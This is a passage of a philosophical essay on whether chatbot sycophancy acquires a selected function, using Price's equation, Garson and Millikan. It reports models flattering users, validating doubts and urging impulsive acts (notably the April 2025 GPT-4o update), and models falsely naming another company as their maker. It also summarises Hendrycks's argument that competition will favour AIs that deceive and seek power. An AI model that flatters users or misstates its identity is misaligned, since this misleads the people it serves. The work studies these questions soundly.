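Training can reward agreement without any user approval. Developers increasingly have a language model grade answers against written criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for criteria that might lead the grader to reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained one copy of a small Llama model with graders that emphasised these values and another with graders that played them down. The first copy agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had chosen these values for their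 likely effect, and values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. A chatbot could become more agreeable because its developers wanted it to be supportive, whether or not users liked the result.

### Whether flattered users come back

Users rate single answers, but a product depends on people returning. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how agreeable 11 leading models were. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer 51% of the time on posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

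The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9–15% higher and their own likelihood of using the adviser again about 13% higher. The sycophantic chatbot also left them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

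Some participants may have been avoiding criticism rather than seeking flattery, since the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also included a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one tended to say that its advice was the most objective.

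In a three-week study by the same group, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot every other day felt increasingly understood by it. But the researchers assigned the chatbots and set the schedule, so the study couldn't show whether flattery makes people choose to return. Cheng and colleagues couldn't show this either, because they measured people's intentions rather than whether they returned, which only companies can easily observe.

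### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed. Another change involved ChatGPT's memory of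 its users, which OpenAI had sometimes seen make sycophancy worse. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a profile of the user came just before the question.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test on some users, giving different versions to different people. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

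By OpenAI's account, some of its own expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the formal checks before release measured it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises the newspaper's stronger version, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns and others overruled it because the A/B test showed users coming back. In both accounts, users' response decided the matter, and OpenAI wrote that it launched the model because the users who had tried it responded well.

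The link between users' approval and the release of an agreeable version is the best documented in the chain, because the company gave that approval as its reason for the release. But users may have approved of the version for reasons other than its agreeableness. The candidates also differed in how well they handled science, coding and intuition, and any of these differences could have helped HH win approval.

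Greater competence does not obviously explain the appeal, though. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by the blogger ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o to suit its users. ChatGPT asked people to choose between two responses, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions with a lot of this training were not much better at science or reasoning. Their appeal must have come mostly from something else, which could include clearer layout or a friendlier tone as well as agreement.

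After the release, OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company also began adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks.

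The restored version may still have had the trait. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the New York Times story, OpenAI's leaders had been receiving puzzling emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI withdrew an extreme version of an agreeable model and left the rest of the line in use.

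### Protests at GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested, and the company brought the model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

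OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, though business customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, since most users had no access to it. Buller's point about the chair bolted to the floor applies here, because GPT-4o and its successors were not competing on equal terms.

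The campaign group #keep4o rejected the description of GPT-4o as excessively flattering, and described people who relied on the model's emotional intelligence in professional, creative and clinical settings. The protesters may not, then, have wanted flattery. Their loyalty is good evidence that GPT-4o's manner kept some customers, but weaker evidence that its agreeableness did.

Some of GPT-4o's manner carried over to later models. OpenAI wrote that the subscribers' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities, a choice of styles such as "Friendly", and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. If GPT-4o had been colder, its admirers would presumably not have asked for its warmth, and the later models might have been colder too. The developers may therefore have matched new models to an old one, which can meet Millikan's conditions for copying even if no weights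 pass between them.

The match was only partial. Fortune reports complaints that GPT-5.2 wasn't enough like GPT-4o, in part because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged users from forming social relationships with it. Warmth also differs from agreeableness, since a chatbot can correct its user in a friendly way. The documented copying therefore concerns warmth, and any copying of agreeableness is an inference. Because users can now adjust the warmth, some of the variation in manner is between settings of one model rather than between models.

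### From a popular version to its successor

OpenAI's accounts don't establish that its popular versions were the parents of later ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it updates ChatGPT by taking a pretrained base model, fine-tuning it on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", and then applying reinforcement learning. A new version made this way need not start from the weights of the last version users liked. The two could be siblings, trained from the same base model, which already defers to claims in the prompt.

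The example responses are a more promising route. If an agreeable version of GPT-4o wrote some of them, fine-tuning on those responses was a form of distillation, and the new model may have copied its agreeableness. OpenAI did not name the models that wrote the examples or explain how it chose those models. It may well have used its most capable models, whether or not they were the most popular.

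Low (2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, provides better evidence that OpenAI reused a training method because of its effect on users. In the article, someone who worked on the model describes the effect of training on user feedback as a "wow" bump in the number of daily users. According to the article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now thought the company had dealt with the worst of the method's side effects and could benefit from the rest. This resembles the earlier example of a company that keeps using the same ratings because the resulting models win approval, except that OpenAI hoped to keep the engagement without the flattery.

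Companies also act against agreeableness, even when doing so loses them users. varunprajan's blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill's finding that OpenAI made ChatGPT safer even though this reduced usage. But The Decoder's summary of Hill's investigation notes that OpenAI continued to treat returning users as a key measure of success and later made ChatGPT warmer again.

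The evidence that revenue leads to copying is thinner than the evidence about usage. The closest example is GPT-4o's return in August 2025, when OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers who had asked for it. But OpenAI cited their working habits and preferences, not their payments, and restoring an old model is different from building a new one from it. None of these accounts describes OpenAI choosing a base or teacher model because its agreeableness had been profitable, though it is reasonable to suppose that a company prefers to build on models that earn money.

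It is also unclear how many customers flattery drives away. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, 45.4% of participants chose one of the less flattering chatbots, so an agreeable product could lose some people while attracting others. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had trouble keeping subscribers and that it missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business markets. It does not link either problem to how agreeable ChatGPT is.

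## Survival without copying in markets and in training

A chatbot can stay on sale because users like its flattery, even if nobody builds another model from that chatbot. On Millikan's theory, the chatbot's survival gives its flattery no direct function, because a trait gets such a function from its ancestors. Some other etiological theorists think survival can be enough. If they are right, flattery could have a function even where no records show that developers built later models from popular ones.

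### Keeping old models and making new ones

The population geneticist George Price proposed a definition of selection that covers both survival and copying. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, apply it to firms and other institutions. The definition compares an earlier set of items with a later set, which may contain the earlier items themselves, copies of them or things derived from them. Selection on a property has occurred if the amounts in the later set depend non-randomly on which earlier items had that property.

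Price used "subset selection" for cases in which some of the original items simply remain. If a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer in a herd, the average speed rises, though no animal has become faster. Bankruptcy can change an industry's average firm in the same way. Hodgson and Knudsen contrast this with "generative selection", in which the successful items leave successors that differ slightly from them. Subset selection eventually stops because each round leaves less variety, while generative selection can continue indefinitely because imperfect copying supplies new variants.

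Price's equation applies to both:

ē ΔX = Cov(e, x) + E(e Δx)

Here x is an item's property, such as its agreeableness, and e is the number of corresponding items, or counterparts, it has in the later set. The average of e is ē, and ΔX is the change in the average property. The covariance, Cov(e, x), is positive if items with more of the property tend to have more counterparts. The last term is the average of the product eΔx, where Δx is the difference in x between an item and its counterparts.

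Suppose a company runs four chatbots with agreeableness scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and retires the two least agreeable. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Since half the models remain, ē is 0.5 and the left side of the equation is 0.1. The covariance is also 0.1, and the last term is zero because the remaining models have not changed.

Now suppose the company replaces all four models with new ones, building two from each of the two most agreeable. Each successor turns out 0.1 less agreeable than its parent, so the new average is 0.6. The covariance is 0.2 and the last term is −0.1. Selection raised agreeableness, and changes made while building the successors undid half of the rise. (The covariance would be the same if the company had chosen those two parents for some other reason.)

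Keeping a popular model in service is subset selection, as when OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Building a successor from the most popular model is generative selection. Starting more instances of a popular model to meet demand falls in between, because these exact copies increase the model's share of all running chatbots but add no new variants.

Hodgson and Knudsen count a rival's imitation as a copy only if the information that makes it resemble the original comes from the original. A rival that distils the popular chatbot meets this condition. Another rival might read that warm chatbots sell well and hire writers to draft warm answers. Its chatbot would not be a copy, because the information about how to sound warm came from the writers, even though the popular chatbot prompted the work.

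### Functions for things that only survive

The philosopher Justin Garson thinks that subset selection can create functions too. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some items last longer than others because of what they do.

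His main example is the synapse, a junction through which one nerve cell signals to another. Synapses compete, though they don't have offspring. In a normal kitten, most cells in one layer of the visual cortex respond to both eyes. In the 1960s, researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens. After a few months, most of these cells responded only to the eye that had been left open, even once the other was uncovered.

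In kittens with both eyes covered, the cells went on responding to both eyes as usual. The researchers inferred that when only one eye was covered, active synapses from the open eye had driven out the idle ones, which had not just withered from disuse. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses acquired the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, because doing so is why they survived.

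Garson argues that philosophers accepted selection-based theories of function because these theories separate functions from accidents, explain why a trait exists, and allow a trait to malfunction. A theory based on differential retention can do all of this without requiring copying, so Garson considers the requirement arbitrary.

Suppose a company reviews its models every three months and retires the one with the fewest users. One model survives six reviews because people enjoy its flattery, but the company never builds anything from that model. If Garson's theory applies to products, the flattery could acquire the function of winning approval within that model. On Millikan's theory, the six reviews contribute nothing to the flattery's function.

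Garson offers the theory as an account of biological functions and does not claim that it covers artefacts. But a toaster can malfunction too, and people explain each of its parts by what that part does. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg argues that if meeting Garson's three requirements were enough to bring functions under one theory, that theory would have to cover artefact functions too. Garson has since suggested that some social institutions might acquire functions by outlasting others, so extending the theory to commercial products would not be a large step.

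### Rocks on a beach

The best-known objection is that differential retention is very common, even among things that don't seem to have functions. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because their hardness slows erosion by the waves. But resisting erosion doesn't seem to be the function of their hardness, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned.

Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion does not affect another's. But Karen Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile grind against one another. Garson answered that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbours, whereas members of a population affect many others. In a review of *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, Conley (2020) then imagined a machine that shakes a container of rocks so hard that almost every rock collides with almost every other, and the harder rocks still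 last longest.

The philosopher Peter Schulte suggested that the missing condition is competition. A fast mouse that reaches a food pellet before a slow one benefits by doing something that harms the slow mouse, but a hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one. In 2024 Garson adopted a modified version of this idea, defining a population as individuals of the same type that use a common resource and thereby affect one another's ability to use it. The interaction can be cooperative, as when one animal helps another reach a water hole.

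Chatbots meet this definition more easily than rocks do. A company's models share a limited supply of computer chips, so keeping one in service can leave too few for another. Rival chatbots also compete for a limited number of subscribers. It is less clear which products are of the same type. A chatbot may lose users to a search engine or a human therapist, which resembles competition between species. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* presents functions acquired through competition between species as another case in which Garson's theory seems to include too much.

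Conley doubts that anyone can define a population without mentioning reproduction. Biologists do not treat two interacting species as one population, and he suggests this may be because the species don't reproduce with each other. If so, the definition of a population would reintroduce the copying requirement, and a chatbot's flattery would not acquire a function just by surviving six reviews.

### Conflicting functions and derived functions

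Fagerberg's main objection is that Garson's theory can make the same effect of a trait both a function and a dysfunction. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue things such as food and sex. In a person addicted to cocaine, selection among synapses may have given part of that system the function of pursuing cocaine instead. When the person gives up food for cocaine, the system performs this newer function and, in doing so, fails to perform the one it evolved for.

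Garson accepts such conflicts and replies that traditional theories have them too. Among water striders, for example, selection between individuals can favour sexual aggression while selection between groups works against it. Conflicts also seem natural in commercial products. Training might select a component of a chatbot for giving correct answers, while the chatbot survives in the market because the same component lets users win arguments. If that conflict is a real part of the product's history, a theory that includes it is not obviously flawed.

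Roloff defends Millikan in a different way, arguing that her theory can already give functions to synapses because the process that selects them evolved by natural selection and passes on derived functions to its products. Garson and the philosopher David Papineau had offered drug use as a counterexample, arguing that it produces synapses with functions that Millikan's theory cannot give them. Normally a rewarding experience releases dopamine, which strengthens the synapses behind the behaviour that led to the reward. Some drugs release dopamine directly, so they strengthen the synapses behind drug-seeking even without a reward.

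Roloff answers that a product can have a derived function even if the process that made it worked only approximately as it used to. Otherwise Millikan could not say that a false belief is still a belief. So the drug-seeking synapses still get derived functions from the conditioning system that produced them. He adds that this doesn't refute Garson, since a synapse could have both a derived function and one from its own survival. But in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023), Roloff argues that functions based on persistence explain less than those based on copying, and are at best a marginal case.

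For an item to have a function based on survival, Garson's theory also requires the item itself to have gone through several rounds of selection, whereas a derived function requires only a suitable producer.

### Whether training selects or only alters

A training step adjusts all the weights of one model together rather than choosing among rival models. Training is therefore not the clearest case of selection in a model's history, though it might seem so because it keeps whatever reduces the model's errors.

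Under Hebb's rule in neuroscience, the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly activates the other. Garson argues that this strengthening alone creates no new function, because nothing competes with the strengthened connection. Similarly, fine-tuning lowered the earlier toy model's length weight without any competition from its agreement weight.

Other parts of a network do compete. Suppose two components make a model agree with its user. One detects the user's opinion and has strength *a*. The other makes the model more likely to open with "You're right" and has strength *b*. The model's score for an agreeing reply is 2*a* + *b*. Both strengths start at 0, and the target score in training is 1.

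With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.2 to *a* and 0.1 to *b*, so the score becomes 0.5. This halves the error, so the next step is half as large. Training brings *a* close to 0.4 and *b* close to 0.2, where almost no error remains. The opinion detector then supplies 0.8 of the score and the opening phrase 0.2. Without the detector, *b* would have risen to 1.

The detector held back the other component by correcting errors that either could have corrected. This resembles the competition between the kittens' eyes, where idle synapses did better without active rivals. Researchers could run the same test on a real network by disabling one component early in training and checking whether another develops in its place.

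Competition during training can also eliminate a structure. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small network learning a form of addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. The network first memorised the training examples and then gradually developed a general method. The general method survived, but a penalty on large weights during training removed the memorised answers once the network no longer needed them.

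This looks much more like retention than the change in the length weight did. But the general method was not there at the start, so training built the structure as well as retaining it. It is also unclear whether a general method and a set of memorised answers are individuals "of the same type", as Garson's definition requires.

Reinforcement learning is closer to ordinary selection, because the model tries out different answers. The training program might have it write eight replies to a user's poem and reinforce the three highest-scoring ones, which flatter the user. The same happens when an animal tries several movements and repeats the one that brought food.

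Millikan and Garson both think that trial and error can create functions. For Millikan, the later behaviour is a copy of the earlier behaviour that worked, while Garson suspects that nothing is really copied and that the animal just keeps one disposition rather than another. The chatbot fits Millikan's description, because its later replies would have been blunter if the successful ones had been blunt.

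On both theories, then, flattery could acquire a direct function within a single training run, without a series of models. Millikan still requires a lineage, but it can consist of replies. The function would come from what earlier replies did in training, which was usually to get a high score from a reward model. The replies would have won people's approval only if people had scored them directly.

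Flattery that triggers a high score without helping the user resembles a drug that releases dopamine without a reward. On Roloff's approach, the component that produces the flattery could still have a derived function from the training process, such as producing helpful answers, which it would be failing to perform. On Garson's theory, the component might also have the function of getting high scores, if it had beaten rivals by doing so.

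### Products that makers copy because they sell

Some philosophers have applied copying-based accounts of function to artefacts. Beth Preston argued in 1998 that manufacturers reproduce spoons because earlier spoons were good for eating with, much as wings persist because earlier wings were good for flying. Crawford Elder described familiar artefacts as members of "copied kinds", whose makers keep copying a form because earlier items with it did a certain job.

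A product's function can change even if the product barely does. Play-Doh began as a paste for cleaning coal soot off wallpaper. Demand fell as fewer homes burned coal. Then a nursery school teacher found that children enjoyed modelling with the paste, and in the 1950s its makers began selling it as a toy. On a copying theory that gives most weight to recent history, Play-Doh is now for modelling, because modelling explains why factories still make it.

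A chatbot that a company designed to answer questions could go through a similar change. If customers mostly bought it for reassurance, and the company built each version from the last because of those sales, giving reassurance could become one of its functions. Customers who bought it for some other reason would not change that function, just as a person who cleans a wall with Play-Doh does not change what Play-Doh is for.

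Economists have long debated whether markets select in this way. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a market can favour profitable firms even if their managers do not know why they are profitable. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer who knew this could predict which road would still have travellers on it, even though none of them had planned well. This is subset selection, which does not require the remaining travellers to have taught anyone their route.

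In 1982, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described a market process closer to copying. They compared a firm's routines, its established ways of doing things, to genes. Profitable firms grow and use their routines more widely, while unprofitable ones search for new routines. Hodgson and Knudsen give the example of a headquarters that uses one template to open many outlets. An AI company's training recipe could spread in the same way. If the recipe produced models that flatter users, and the resulting sales led the company to use the recipe for more products, the market would have helped to copy the recipe behind the flattery, even if the company copied no weights.

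The political theorist Jon Elster objected that social scientists often assume such processes without showing that they occur. Finding that a practice benefits a group does not explain why the practice exists. In the early 1980s he set out what a functional explanation has to show. The practice must have an effect that benefits the group. The people responsible for the practice must not intend that effect, and the group must not recognise how the practice produces it. The effect must also keep the practice going through a causal loop that passes through the group.

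To explain flattery by its profitability, Elster would require evidence for every step from a pleased user to the company's next decision about what to build. Showing that flattery raises revenue and that later chatbots also flatter isn't enough, because the earlier and later chatbots might have learned to flatter from the same human writing. Elster also requires that nobody recognise the connection, which is stricter than anything in Millikan's definition. If a company noticed that flattery was profitable and kept it for that reason, Elster would call this an intentional explanation, but the flattery could still have a proper function.

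Elster also doubted that markets have enough time to select, since conditions may change before the less efficient firms disappear. This is a serious problem for a product line that changes every few months. A trait may do well in one version because a rival is temporarily weak, and the rival may improve before the company releases the next version.

### Competition as natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the much broader claim that competition between companies and between militaries will subject AI systems to natural selection. He argued that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, later ones tend to resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. Companies that hand over more work to AI with less supervision may outcompete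 more cautious ones, and others will then imitate them. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that deceive people and gain power, even if nobody wants those traits.

Selection can occur even when people do the choosing. Hodgson and Knudsen note that Darwin used the deliberate choices of animal breeders to illustrate natural selection, and that selection among firms always involves human choices, even when nobody chose the overall outcome. But people can also choose against a trait, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its most sycophantic update. Lewontin's conditions do not settle whether competition usually overwhelms such choices, which is an empirical question.

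Researchers could use Price's equation to begin studying how agreeableness changes across generations of open models. They could measure the agreeableness of thousands of models on Hugging Face and count each model's descendants. The covariance between the two would show whether more agreeable models leave more descendants, and the equation's transmission term would show whether developers make the descendants more or less agreeable than their parents.

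Selection can also act only on traits that already exist. In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) describe natural selection as a passive filter that lets some working traits through and blocks others. On this view, users' preferences can favour flattery only once training has produced a model that flatters. They also conclude that a trait's function lies in the work it does for the organism now, which would rule out functions based on history. A defender of Millikan can accept that selection is a filter but reply that filtering still explains why a trait remains common.

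Hendrycks's second condition is also weaker than Millikan's copying requirement, because it requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones. If companies trained each new chatbot from scratch on the same data and went out of business when their chatbots stopped flattering users, flattery could spread through the industry by natural selection in Hendrycks's sense. But no chatbot's flattery would be copied from an earlier chatbot's, so on Millikan's theory it could have a proper function only through the data and methods that the surviving companies reused.

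## Whether the trait is there because of its past effects

A company might build each new chatbot from the old one that was best at writing code, and that one might also have been the most flattering each time. Winning users' approval would then not be a direct function of the later chatbots' flattery, because the company never chose a model for its flattery. But a record of which models were used to build later ones could look the same as if users' approval had decided which were chosen.

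### The same figures from different causes

Price's equation makes the difficulty precise. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in terms of relative fitness:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

This is the equation from the four-chatbot example with both sides divided by the average number of descendants. A version's relative fitness, w, is its number of descendants divided by that average, so w averages 1. Its agreeableness is now written z, and z̄ is the average agreeableness.

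The equation follows from these definitions. The new average weights each version by its w, so it is E(w(z + Δz)), which equals E(wz) + E(wΔz). Subtracting the old average, E(z), gives a change of E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Since w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z, so the change is Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Suppose a company has three equally common versions.

| Version | Agreeableness (z) | Descendants | Relative fitness (w) |
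|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 3 | 1.5 |

The average of wz is (0.1 + 0.5 + 1.2)/3, or 0.6, and the average agreeableness is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.1. If the descendants are exactly as agreeable as their parents, the last term is zero and average agreeableness rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If retraining makes each descendant 0.05 less agreeable than its parent, the last term is −0.05 and average agreeableness rises only to 0.55.

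Now suppose that A, B and C scored 60%, 70% and 80% on a coding test, and the company gave them one, two and three descendants because of those scores, without looking at users' ratings. The better coders flattered more only because they had received more of the training that encouraged both coding skill and flattery. Every figure in the calculation stays the same, so selection still raises average flattery to 0.6 and retraining still lowers it to 0.55, although users' enjoyment of flattery played no part.

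Gardner stresses that the Price equation is a mathematical identity and predicts nothing. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that its terms have causal meaning only when combined with a causal model, a set of assumptions about which variables affect which. In the coding example, the causal model is that training affects both agreeableness and coding, and only coding affects the number of descendants.

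A covariance of zero can also be misleading, because opposite effects can cancel out. If flattering versions of a model attracted more users but cost more to run, they might leave no more descendants than blunt versions, even though flattery had helped them.

Even when flattery does cause the extra copying, there may be no single answer to how much of a change came from selection. Suppose the company corrects its most popular version hardest, so that A's descendants are as agreeable as A, B's are 0.05 less agreeable than B, and C's are 0.10 less agreeable than C. Average agreeableness then rises by 0.033. It would have fallen by 0.05 if all the versions had left equally many descendants, so selection made a difference of +0.083. It would have risen by 0.1 if retraining had changed nothing, so retraining made a difference of −0.067. These differences add up to 0.017, half of the actual rise,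 because C had both the most descendants and the largest correction.

### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" separates the two explanations of the figures. *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) illustrates it with a salt shaker that contains thin white grains and thick pink ones. Only the thin grains fit through the holes. There is selection of white grains, because those come out, but the selection is for thinness, because that lets them through.

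Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, defines selection for a trait as occurring in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Karen Neander based her account of functions on this notion, and held that selection of a trait, without selection for it, does not give it a function. If the company chose versions for their coding, there was selection for coding but only selection of flattery, so flattery got no function from that choice.

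A trait can spread without being selected for in two common ways. One gene may have two effects, only one of them useful, and selection for the useful effect spreads the other too. Or two genes may lie so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit both, so a useless or even harmful gene can spread along with a useful neighbour. Biologists call this second process genetic hitchhiking.

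Both could happen in language models. The same weights might make a model better at explaining things and more inclined to praise people. But even traits that depend on separate weights will spread together when a company copies the whole file. Hitchhiking should therefore be common wherever developers copy models whole, and a model's success is weak evidence that any particular trait was selected for.

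Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini rejected the distinction for natural selection. They argued that if exactly the same animals have hearts that pump and hearts that thump, nothing could make it true that there was selection for only one of these traits, since natural selection has no mind to tell them apart. Sober replies that no mind is needed, because "selection for" pumping means only that pumping, rather than thumping, caused the animals to survive.

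*Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* argues that functions based on selection cannot causally explain why traits exist, because natural selection causes nothing and is only a statistical summary of individual births, lives and deaths. This objection has less force for commercial products. Defenders of this view of selection accept causes at the level of individuals, and a product line has few enough members that one could, with the right records, trace each copy to the decision that produced it.

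### Models that give another company's name

Some chatbots wrongly identify themselves as another company's model, and this trait is probably a hitchhiking one. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes several cases. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and directed a user to an OpenAI page. Li and colleagues found that seven of the 27 models they tested were confused about their identity.

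Newer models do this too. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. Five named OpenAI, including models from the Allen Institute for AI and the Chinese company StepFun. Four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic; some named more than one company.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tried to provoke such mistakes by hiding questions about identity in stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, with up to three follow-up questions. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. These were trick questions, so the rates in ordinary use may be much lower.

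A student model can pick up a false name from its teacher. For example, a model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers called itself Claude in about half of samples. Li and colleagues instead attribute models' false claims about their identity to hallucination, because the confused models' outputs differed too much from those of the models they claimed to be. This difference is good evidence that nobody had relabelled another company's model, but the name could still be a copy. If a model learned to say "OpenAI made me" from web pages full of ChatGPT's replies, it would have used a different name had those replies done so. Copying is a less likely explanation for Baidu's ERNIE, which claimed to come from "OpenCore AI".

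When a model gets a false name from another model's answers, the name's effects on users don't seem to explain the copying. Developers train on those answers because they are good, and the name comes with them. *Just Ask* suggests that the labs named most often are those whose text dominates other companies' training data. The false name therefore becomes common because its source model was successful. In terms of Price's equation, saying "OpenAI made me" could covary strongly with leaving descendants.

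The trait also seems to harm the models that have it. In a survey by Li and colleagues, mistaken identity reduced users' trust more than logical errors did, and over 49% of users expressed disappointment in the developers. Companies appear to be removing the trait. iFlytek has corrected Spark. Krishna and Jain found that the rate of direct false claims fell from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that the developers trained the newer versions more firmly on their own identity.

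So misleading users about who made the model is not a function of the false name. The phrase might still have an older function, though. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to give its name so that users would know which model they were talking to, and a student model's copy of the phrase could have that function but fail to perform it. Gemini's doubts about the current year, which some of its students copied, may be a clearer example of hitchhiking, since they don't seem to have helped anyone.

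### Versions equal in skill but unequal in flattery

We can find out whether whisky or ice makes people drunk by serving each without the other, and we don't need a theory of selection to do it. Sober points out that biologists do the same with genes that always occur together. They disable one, then the other, then both, and compare how well the organisms survive and reproduce.

The corresponding test for flattery needs models in which flattery and skill don't always rise together. In the example of three versions they do, so no analysis of those versions could separate their effects. It would help to add two versions in which one trait changes without the other.

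| Version | Coding score | Agreeableness | Descendants if only agreeableness matters | Descendants if only coding matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 70% | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 80% | 0.8 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 80% | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 60% | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |

If D and E each left two descendants, both traits would seem to matter. Developers would have to keep speed, price, warmth of tone and other features the same across versions. Researchers have already trained two copies of a model to differ in willingness to accept harm but not significantly in general ability, and a similar method might work for flattery.

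The experiments in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots cover only half of such a test, because they did not measure whether users' approval affects which model a company builds on. In a full test, the company would use its usual procedure to choose the parent of its next model from versions that differ in flattery, and the people choosing would not be told about that difference.

A test run today also measures selection today, whereas a function depends on past selection. Sober notes that present experiments can still help answer questions about the past. AI companies have an advantage over biologists because they can load an old model from storage and make a copy that flatters less. But they can't bring back the users it had at the time, who may have enjoyed flattery more when it was new. Records of old tests and launch meetings would therefore also be valuable evidence, especially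 if they covered the candidates the company rejected.

### Why this particular model flatters

If such evidence established selection for flattery, that selection would explain why flattering chatbots are common. On Sober's view, though, it would not explain why any individual chatbot flatters. Matthen illustrates this with tigers. If tigers without stripes starved because prey easily spotted them, selection explains why most tigers have stripes. But any particular tiger has stripes because its ancestors did, and the deaths of unstriped tigers arguably don't help explain why it has them.

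*The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch 2012) reconstructs Sober's argument for organisms with one parent. Organism 2 has trait B and leaves no offspring. Organism 3 has trait G and leaves two, organisms 4 and 5, which also have G. If selection had favoured B instead, organism 3 would have had either no offspring or offspring with G. Either way, organism 4 would not have existed with B. Sober concludes that selection explains how many offspring organism 3 had, but not why organism 4 has G rather than B.

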